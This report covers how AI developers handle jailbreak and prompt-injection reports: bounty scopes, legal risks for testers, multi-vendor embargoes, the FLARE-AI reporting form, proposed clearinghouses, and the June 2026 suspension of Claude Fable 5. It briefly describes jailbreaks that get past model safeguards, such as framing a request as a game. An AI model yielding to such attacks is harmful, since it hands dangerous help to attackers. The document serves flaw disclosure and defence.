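The numbers are small, but vendors were clearly more willing to accept a flaw that caused familiar security damage, such as exposing another customer's data. A finder therefore has a better chance of having a report accepted by showing what an attacker could steal or change than by showing only that the model broke a rule. When vendors explained an exclusion, eight said the flaw had no demonstrated security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such flaws were hard to reproduce.

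The study takes its title from a phrase Google used, but Google was not refusing reports. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a useful feature and need protections around it. The programme accepted reports of abuse risks. OpenAI did exclude model problems from its bounty programme. In a 2024 version of its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes, OpenAI said these problems were not separate bugs that it could fix directly. It asked people to report them through a different form.

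#### Three postures

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- *Proactive* (46 vendors). Nine of these encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Another 29 added AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, took AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel.
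- *Silent* (115 vendors). These had a reporting channel but had not updated their own policies to cover AI flaws.
- *Restrictive* (103 vendors). Seven of these explicitly refused AI reports, and the other 96 were the vendors without any channel.

These labels describe what companies had published by August 2025, which can differ from what they do. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, was in the silent group, yet it had repaired a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The restrictive group consists mostly of companies that had published nothing, so its size doesn't show widespread hostility to AI research. Several companies in the proactive group excluded jailbreaks.

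#### The lag

The researchers also compared the policies with academic papers and with 320 incidents from a public database, and found that vendors' policies were usually the last to cover a type of flaw. The first academic attack that extracted a model appeared in 2016, but Google and Microsoft did not list such attacks as eligible until 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the study, Asana accepted reports of prompt injection as early as 2020, but that date needs checking because the paper gives both March and June.

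Some delay is unavoidable, since a company can't list an attack that nobody has described. Companies may also have repaired such flaws under general rules before naming them in a policy. It is harder to explain why only 5% of vendors accepted reports of discrimination, toxic content and misinformation, when these problems accounted for 41% of the incidents. The true gap may be smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably favours visible harms over less visible security breaches.

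### What five developers offer

Several programmes have changed since the study. The table shows where someone with a jailbreak could take it in the summer of 2026.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Main conditions | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Private programme, by application | Non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Claude Fable 5 | Agree the timing of publication | None |
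| Anthropic, other subjects | E-mail | Enough detail to replicate the problem | None stated |
| OpenAI, biology | Private programme, by application | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, other subjects | Outside the standing public bounty; occasional private campaigns | Vary by campaign | Varies |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No guarantee of action | None |
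| Meta | Outside the scope of its disclosure programme | – | None |
| SpaceXAI | E-mail to the safety team | Outside the paid bounty | None |

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It covers text that hijacks a user's agent, and model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning. It excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $7,500. For biology, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary competition into a permanent private programme in July and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

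Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it also excludes jailbreaks, which Google prefers to hear about through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this route and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for unlawful content. Neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked, as opposed to what the model had said.

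Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers more than reporting channels, which may be why Google scored as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, even though those two pay for some jailbreaks.

#### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

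Anthropic selects applicants to test its models for biological jailbreaks and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers them free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards, and a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this programme and OpenAI's as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's terms name only biological threats and OpenAI's refer to a biosafety challenge. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons can't tell from these terms whether either company would pay for it.

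Anthropic runs an unpaid programme in which security researchers can submit jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 that relate to cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone may take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers.

Anthropic has also published a list of the cyber requests its classifiers are meant to block, which helps a finder judge whether they have found a gap. The company always forbids help with ransomware. It also blocks help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), at least until it can identify legitimate users better. It is less worried about searches of publicly reachable computer systems, but its filters stop many of those requests as a precaution. Getting the model to reveal its general instructions doesn't count as a flaw,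 because Anthropic publishes them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its cyber capabilities, so Anthropic urgently needed to show that it could handle jailbreak reports. The timing fits this explanation, but there could be other reasons. Defenders can use published cyber findings, whereas few people have a legitimate need for a working method of getting bioweapons information from a model. That would justify more caution about publishing full prompts, but it is harder to see why it would require an indefinite ban on mentioning a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

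### Legal exposure

A developer can close the account of someone who breaks its usage policy by testing a model without an invitation. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Terms of service often also prohibit "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". Cohen and Sherrets, two HackerOne employees, warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of these terms can deter researchers. This is a problem for people reporting jailbreaks, because a good report needs a success rate over many attempts, and the practical way to measure one is to send prompts automatically.

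The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, adds a second risk. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy restrains federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether getting a model to produce harmful text counts as security research. HackerOne has asked the department to explicitly extend the protection to AI research.

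Copyright law may also apply. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act limits when people may bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. If a court treated a model's safeguards as such a control, a jailbreak could be unlawful even if the finder copied nothing. HackerOne has supported an exemption for good-faith AI research.

#### What safe harbours promise

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that did not. Anthropic's safe harbour promises no legal action against someone who researches and discloses flaws in good faith under its policy, but the company reserves the sole right to decide who has done so. Its 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of models, yet invites people to report jailbreaks. A researcher could reasonably wonder whether the promise covers the testing needed to find a jailbreak.

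Under SpaceXAI's terms, people who join its bounty do so at their own risk and can recover no more than $200 in damages from xAI.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it undertakes to do three things:

1. It treats good-faith AI research as authorised and takes no legal action over it.
2. It grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the testing.
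3. It supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

The protection covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older promises did not clearly cover. HackerOne also advises against letting a company decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, a power Anthropic keeps for itself.

Companies must choose to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour, while its older safe harbour for ordinary software is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne's launch announcement named no company that had adopted the AI version. Its record of Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, now closed, shows Anthropic under the older safe harbour, but the field for the AI version is blank. Both fields are blank for the current bounty, which may only mean that nobody has filled them in.

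A company that adopts the AI version does not have to accept or pay for jailbreak reports, because the safe harbour does not change the programme's scope. The safe harbour also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. The shop in the earlier example could authorise a customer to test its assistant, but it could not promise that the model's developer would not act against the customer.

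### Submission and grading

Developers need evidence they can reproduce, and some set a minimum success rate. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. This rule keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it can exclude serious flaws. An attack that works 40% of the time doesn't qualify, yet it has about a 78% chance of working at least once in three independent attempts.

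The developer then grades the report. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. It has the final say, and finders can't see the internal rubric it uses, so they have little basis for disputing the result. OpenAI sets its own biosafety challenge and may pay a smaller sum for partial success.

A company has some reason to keep parts of its rubric private. A detailed list of questions that a biological weapons expert would consider useful might help someone build such a weapon. But the company could publish its general criteria without the questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want enough detail for a specialist to tell whether a report qualifies, and they suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders could override the expert, but each override would be counted in published statistics, so a developer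 that routinely downgraded findings would damage its reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that a flaw one developer treats as top severity might get little attention from another. A shared scale would make such differences easier to see.

#### A report that got no answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's e-mail address for model safety. By his account, the report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI invites people to report safety issues and says it takes every report seriously.

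This is one report, described by the person who sent it, and the company may have acted without telling him. But he could not know whether anyone had read the report or fixed the flaw. Publishing the jailbreak would probably have got a faster response, but it would also have given everyone the method.

#### How liability can discourage record-keeping

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silences. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, which depends partly on what the company knew. Suppose a developer receives a report of a jailbreak in March, rates it as severe and takes until June to fix it. If someone uses the jailbreak to hurt people in April, the victims' lawyers could use the rating to argue that the company knew of the danger and acted too slowly. If nobody had assessed the report, the lawyers would have less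 evidence to show a jury.

Silence only partly protects a company, however. The finder keeps a copy of the report, and an automated reply shows that it arrived. A court might also judge a company harshly for setting up a safety address and ignoring what people sent to it. Companies therefore have more reason to avoid writing candid internal assessments than to avoid receiving reports. The same incentive could also lead them to prefer private programmes, where a non-disclosure agreement keeps the finder from publicising the flaw.

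Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies worry about liability. They cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their models. OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism, while Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's initial support shows that liability affected at least one developer's lobbying, but not that it has ever caused a company to ignore a jailbreak report.

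### Repair

Developers say little about how many reports lead to repairs, though Google is a partial exception. It received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounties, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to take protective measures, which is close to the rate for Google's bug bounties overall. This suggests that reports about AI products can be as useful as other reports. The rate isn't specific to jailbreaks, however, and doesn't measure how well the protections worked.

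No developer in the table publishes a deadline for repairing a jailbreak. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its ordinary bounty within three business days, but commits to a repair only "to the extent feasible". Gleave says that even developers his organisation works closely with do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

The programmes can also stop covering a model before its flaws are fixed. OpenAI stopped accepting biological jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026 and limited the programme to GPT-5.6. This directs testers' effort to the newest model, but someone who found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in August would have received no reward for reporting it.

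### Permission to publish

Once the developer has dealt with the flaw, the finder may want to describe it to get credit or warn others. Whether participants in the private biology programmes may do so depends on the agreement they signed to join.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a fixed one, or details of the safeguards and models they tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI that cover every prompt, model response, finding and message. Although participants need Anthropic's permission to discuss their own work, the company may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

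Developers have good reason to want secrecy at first, since readers could use a published method before the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but argue that an embargo of a few months would deal with the danger. Under their proposal, finders would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but could describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or the embargo ends. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers without waiting.

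A time limit would leave some risk, because someone who learned the general idea could look for a variant that the fix had missed. But an indefinite ban on disclosure stops other researchers from building on the work and keeps the public from learning how often a developer's safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Anthropic's cyber programme shows that at least one developer will accept coordinated timing without a non-disclosure agreement for a dangerous class of jailbreaks.

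Strict terms may also keep capable people away. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its own faults, especially when it may not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum. Commenters objected that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and still could not speak about it. A forum thread can't show how many skilled testers stayed away. Some finders, however, publish their jailbreaks on social media without privately warning the developer.

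Outside the closed programmes, Anthropic's rules are looser but still give it control over timing. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. It sets no date after which they can publish without that permission, whereas CERT/CC usually sets a limit of 45 days.

The two sets of rules conflict most plainly when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic asks finders to report a shared flaw separately to each affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. But the agreement for its biology programme forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, and the published terms make no exception for other developers. A participant would therefore need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI, which a finder outside the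 programme could do immediately.

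## Reporting one flaw to several developers

A finder who has signed no such agreement is free to warn every company whose model has the flaw, and usually nobody else will. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, and saw little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run at least one channel with a process for coordinating with other organisations, but having such a process doesn't oblige a company to tell its competitors.

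Attacks have worked across different models since at least 2023, when Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson published attack texts that they had developed on open models and that also worked on several companies' commercial chatbots. In a WIRED article, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) describes a recent case. LayerX, a security company, found a way to bypass the guardrails of AI-equipped web browsers, for example by presenting the interaction to the model as a game. The affected browsers included OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem.

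A security company can track down each vendor, but someone working alone may stop after the first. Suppose the shop's customer finds that the poem trick works on one assistant, and it also works on two other developers' models. The customer would learn this only by trying the trick on those models, which means accepting two more sets of terms and possibly breaking both. Most people don't check other models. Lauren McIlvenny works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. In the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that a reporter may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other vendors share the structural weakness.

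Even a customer who knows which companies are affected must write to each one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

### How an embargo works with several parties

When a flaw affects one developer, the finder and the developer can agree a date between them. With several developers, someone has to keep track of who knows about the flaw, who has fixed it and who is still waiting. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring modelled this problem at CERT/CC, using six events. Three of them happen separately for each vendor:

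- The vendor learns of the flaw.
- The vendor has a fix ready.
- The fix reaches users.

The other three happen once, for everybody:

- The public learns of the flaw.
- A working method of exploiting it becomes public.
- Attackers use it.

Ideally, every vendor completes its own three events before any of the three shared ones occurs. That gives nine desirable orderings for one vendor and 108 for twelve. If this fails, under the model, it is better for the public to hear of the flaw before a working attack method is available, and for both to happen before attacks begin. People who have been warned can at least take precautions.

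Suppose developer A fixes the poem trick within a week and posts an account of it. Developer B is still testing its fix, and nobody has told developer C. B's users are then exposed until B's fix goes live, and C learns of the flaw at the same time as potential attackers. A's post ends the embargo for all three developers, so B and C gain nothing by keeping quiet and may need to warn their own users.

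Householder's Vultron protocol (2022) builds on this model. It gives participants a common way to tell each other whether they have received a report, accepted an embargo or finished a fix. Longpre and colleagues consider it particularly relevant to AI because a single flaw often affects several models or providers.

#### The risk of a leak

Each new participant is another possible source of a leak. If each of *n* participants independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3%, that chance is about 9% with three participants and 31% with twelve.

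Longer embargoes are more likely to leak. If the 3% applies to each month, a three-month embargo has about a 24% chance of leaking with three parties and a 67% chance with twelve. The 3% is an assumption, but it shows why a coordinator can't just tell every developer and wait for the slowest. Leaving out a developer exposes its users, but including it raises the chance of a leak that endangers other developers' users. The coordinator has to weigh how many people use each affected model against how likely its developer is to leak.

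Unlike curl's team, developers that run models on their own servers can add a filter without showing outsiders what it looks for. Someone who already uses the jailbreak will notice when it stops working, but people who don't know the method learn little from the change. Each developer can therefore deploy its fix as soon as it is ready, and the group only has to agree on when to publish.

### A common report

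*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) identified three obstacles to fixing flaws in general-purpose AI: there is no culture of reporting them, there are too few reporting channels such as bug bounties, and outside testers lack legal protection. It recommended that testers use standard reports and that developers set up disclosure programmes that could coordinate responses to flaws shared by several developers' models.

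It also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to the people it concerned. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes the whole supply chain among the recipients. In the shop example, the centre would alert the model's developer, the shop and other businesses that use the model. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, Longpre said that people either e-mailed flaws discreetly to a developer, "never to be seen again", or publicised them on social media. The team was then discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

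#### What FLARE-AI set out to fix

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is a working version of the standard report and a partial version of the centre. The team surveyed twelve existing systems, four belonging to developers and eight that accept reports about anyone's AI, and refined the design with 49 experts. It found five recurring problems:

1. *Channels are hard to find.* Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC.
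2. *Scopes and categories differ.* Each system decides for itself which flaws to accept and how to classify them, so a report written for one may not fit another.
3. *Forms ask for the wrong amount of information.* MITRE, a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, has a form with 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Many forms omit details that developers need, such as the model's exact version and whether the finder reached it through a website or another company's product.
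4. *Recipients rarely coordinate.* Those that do share reports have no common format that other organisations' software can read.
5. *Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material.* Someone who attaches evidence of a model producing it may commit a crime merely by possessing or sending the file.

The fourth problem is the main obstacle to fixing a transferable flaw, but the first three also make it harder to report the flaw to a second or third developer.

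#### How FLARE-AI sends a report

A finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI does not accept the report and refers the finder to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow.

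The finder then describes the flaw and names the affected systems. FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, including the developers of the named models, security coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. The finder chooses who receives the report, and can also download it and send it privately. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

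The form selects developers automatically, based on the models the finder names. If the shop's customer has tested only one model and names only that one, the form cannot detect that the poem trick also works on two others. FLARE-AI can make it easier to send a warning, but someone still has to find out which developers need it. Academics who tried early versions were also unsure whether to select every affected model or indicate in some other way that a flaw was widespread.

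#### One form against three

Longpre and colleagues counted the fields in each form, which makes it possible to estimate how much work FLARE-AI would save.

| Form | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

A finder who reports one flaw to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI must complete 17 or 18 required fields in total if the flaw belongs on OpenAI's security form, or 19 to 23 if it belongs on OpenAI's content form. A single FLARE-AI report has six required fields.

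The saving is smaller for a thorough report, which is what developers want. Completing every field on the three companies' forms takes 26 to 39 answers with OpenAI's security form, or 31 to 47 with its content form. Completing every field on FLARE-AI takes 17 to 30. The finder may still have to answer follow-up questions from each company. Sending one report also doesn't change what each company accepts, so Google's bounty, for instance, will still exclude jailbreaks.

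Before FLARE-AI, CERT/CC already had a form, with 13 required fields, for reporting vulnerabilities in any vendor's system. FLARE-AI accepts more kinds of flaw and can send the report to several organisations at once.

#### Who has agreed to receive reports

FLARE-AI went online as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that at launch it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suitable recipients and a report for the finder to download.

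OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face helped to develop FLARE-AI. According to Longpre and colleagues, several of the organisations they worked with have committed to connecting to it, but helping to design the system does not mean that a developer accepts reports from it. The best-documented connection is with VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Carnegie Mellon University says that specialists there will review what FLARE-AI sends and, if a case warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

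Most of the evidence of FLARE-AI's use comes from its design stage. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for technical questions. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or improves coordination. Neither their paper nor the launch announcement describes a FLARE-AI report leading a second developer to fix a flaw.

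### Who could coordinate

Besides forwarding a report, a coordinator has to reproduce the flaw, find the affected developers, persuade them to accept a disclosure date and decide what to do if one of them stops answering. CERT/CC does this for software and could do more of it for AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new non-profit clearinghouse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would give the task to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US government has also launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle.

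| Candidate | Status | Flaws covered | Who decides when to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Operating since 1988 | Software vulnerabilities and some AI cases | CERT/CC, typically after 45 days or on a negotiated date |
| Non-profit clearinghouse | Proposed in August 2026 | Jailbreaks | The clearinghouse, through a limited embargo |
| CAISI and NSA process | Proposed in June 2026 | Jailbreaks | The US government |
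| Gold Eagle | Announced in July 2026 | Software vulnerabilities | The founding order does not say |

#### CERT/CC

CERT/CC has the most relevant experience. It already brings competing vendors together under an embargo with a deadline, and it has access to an AI security incident response team at the same institute. McIlvenny says that connecting FLARE-AI to this process will let staff examine a flaw across platforms, publish notes about it and assign CVE numbers.

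CVE numbers may suit model flaws less well than software bugs. An advisory for curl can list the affected versions, but Longpre and colleagues note that users of a hosted product may not be able to tell which version they have. They count only two machine-learning entries in the CVE catalogue. That is surprisingly few, perhaps because they excluded ordinary bugs in machine-learning software, which the catalogue does cover. CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so someone reporting a jailbreak that puts no customer's data at risk may have to argue that it qualifies.

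#### A non-profit clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would avoid that argument by creating an organisation specifically for jailbreaks. It would:

1. accept reports throughout the year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked;
2. grade each report against a common standard, with help from outside specialists;
3. notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share ways of blocking the attack;
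4. pay and credit the finder, help them to publish, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take.

The clearinghouse is the only one of the four candidates that would systematically pay finders and show the public how quickly each developer acts. It could also host collections of attacks that developers could use to train their filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members to share information, but the clearinghouse would also be open to outsiders.

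Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating developers to finance the bounties, so the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose flaws it grades. If a company could withdraw its money after an embarrassing report, the clearinghouse would have a reason to be lenient. If developers committed money to a common fund for several years, that pressure would be lower. The clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold working attacks and examples of the dangerous answers they produced. Like FLARE-AI, it would need developers to cooperate.

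#### A process run by CAISI and the NSA

CNAS made its proposal after a dispute over Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model within days of its release in June 2026, and US officials heard about it. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then cut off all public access. The company described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration said a highly credible partner had reported it.

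Under the proposal, the two agencies would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then assess the risk, inform the rest of the government and authorise publication. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

Testing across models is the best feature of this plan, because it would identify affected developers without relying on the finder. CAISI has done such work under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Fable dispute, an independent attempt to reproduce the attack could have shown how serious the attack was before anyone took the model offline.

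The dispute also shows why some people might hesitate to report. A developer has more to lose by reporting a jailbreak to a government that has restricted a model over one. The NSA gathers intelligence as well as defending systems, so finders may doubt that it would always want a jailbreak closed. Finders and developers outside the United States have further reason to be wary. Publication would also require the government's approval. CNAS argues that a standing process would make official reactions more predictable, which might ease developers' fear of restrictions but would do less to address the other concerns.

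#### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with volunteers from the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

The order directs this clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them and help distribute patches. Despite the clearinghouse's name, the order does not mention jailbreaks or any other flaw in a model's behaviour.

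When the Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched on 14 July, the White House (2026) likewise described a system to "receive and patch cyber vulnerabilities". The law firm K&L Gates says in its alert *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the clearinghouse uses advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses across critical infrastructure. It had already begun to take in and prioritise such vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

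A bug in the ordinary software around a model should still fall under Gold Eagle's mandate. The attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 combined two software bugs with an attack on the model, so the mandate would cover the bugs but not clearly the attack on the model. Someone with a jailbreak that works purely through text has no reason to expect Gold Eagle to act. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of the reporting chain that the government wants, but they could send Gold Eagle reports of software vulnerabilities without Gold Eagle accepting jailbreaks.

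#### A public database

A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 comes closer to covering model flaws. Knight reports that it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. A database can show that several companies' models share a problem, but someone would still have to negotiate any embargo and help developers write fixes.

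Rumman Chowdhury, founder of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, told Knight that any such scheme must cope with a flood of reports, many of them trivial, and needs the backing of a credible institution. CERT/CC has that credibility in software security, while CAISI has more experience of testing leading models. CAISI could identify the affected models and CERT/CC could manage the embargo. This would not require a new institution, but both organisations would need enough staff and money to handle the cases.

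### Whether the software model carries over

All four candidates borrow from software security. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying its existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Besides the confidential models, immature defences and obscure causes already described, they point to four differences from ordinary software:

- Attacks often work on many kinds of model, so they don't belong to one product.
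- Incidents could be much more frequent.
- The same model can serve very different purposes.
- Ordinary security failures and attacks on a model can be hard to tell apart.

They give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green, which could be disastrous in a self-driving car but merely inconvenient at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. A single severity rating for the underlying model would be wrong for at least one of these uses. Software has a milder form of the same problem, since the importance of a bug in a shared component also depends on where the component is installed.

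#### If every model is vulnerable

Multi-party disclosure is harder if attacks aren't specific to one product, because a coordinator normally begins by finding out which products have a flaw. Bieringer and colleagues say that virtually all models are potentially vulnerable to known types of attack, so recording those weaknesses again achieves little. They want reports to concentrate on the weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

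Reporting every jailbreak to every developer is too broad. In FAR.AI's tests, hundreds of attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models may be vulnerable to some jailbreak, but a particular jailbreak can work on only some of them. A coordinator that tests which models are affected can warn the right companies and limit how many people know about the jailbreak.

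#### If there are too many reports

Bieringer and colleagues also point out that a response to a software vulnerability can occupy engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers. A company could not repeat that process for every malicious prompt. Security researchers similarly warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with small variations in wording could overwhelm a shared system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for identical text.

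Grouping attacks by technique would help with a set like FAR.AI's successful attacks on Grok 4.5, many of which share techniques. It would require far fewer negotiations than the 385 needed if each expert-built attack had its own case. Google receives a modest number of AI reports, so the volume might be manageable, although a channel that accepted jailbreaks would probably receive many more.

#### If there is no complete fix

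An embargo is easiest to justify when it gives vendors time to finish a fix. With a jailbreak, one developer may block the method within a day while another finds only a partial defence. If everyone waits for a complete fix, the embargo might never end, so the group needs to agree a final date at the start, as CERT/CC does, and decide how much of the method to publish if some models remain vulnerable.

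Bieringer and colleagues propose batches of malicious inputs, which would let organisations share the cost of preparing for the next round of improvements. This suits large numbers of minor flaws, but it is too slow for a universal jailbreak that already works on several models, because attackers would be using the jailbreak while developers waited for the next batch.

#### What survives the objection

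Bieringer and colleagues still want an independent organisation to receive reports. They suggest that when a developer uses a public model to demonstrate a flaw found in its own, the organisation should check that the demonstration is faithful and conceal whose model originally had the flaw. The developer could then warn its competitors without admitting that its own product had failed, although they might guess the source in a field with only a few leading developers.

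They are wary of giving this role to a government body, and cite the funding crisis that threatened MITRE's work on the CVE catalogue in 2025. They prefer an independent party that undergoes regular audits. They therefore object to using software procedures unchanged, but still see a need for a coordinator. Two of them, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, also worked on FLARE-AI, which can format its reports for both CERT/CC and the CVE catalogue.

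## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A coordinator handling several jailbreaks has to decide which to address first, and a developer has to decide whether a jailbreak justifies taking a product offline. In June 2026, when developers and governments had no common scale for such decisions, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum published a similar one in November.

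### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and relied on safeguards to keep people from using the model's most dangerous hacking abilities.

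Fable 5 stayed online for three days. The following sequence comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies mostly on unnamed sources:

- *Thursday 11 June, evening.* Amazon calls administration officials to share a report on how its researchers jailbroke the model. At least five other companies call senior officials that evening or the next morning.
- *Friday 12 June, early.* Officials talk to Anthropic for hours but fail to persuade it to withdraw the model.
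- *1 p.m. Eastern time.* The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat.
- *About 5.30 p.m.* The White House sends a letter placing both models under export controls.
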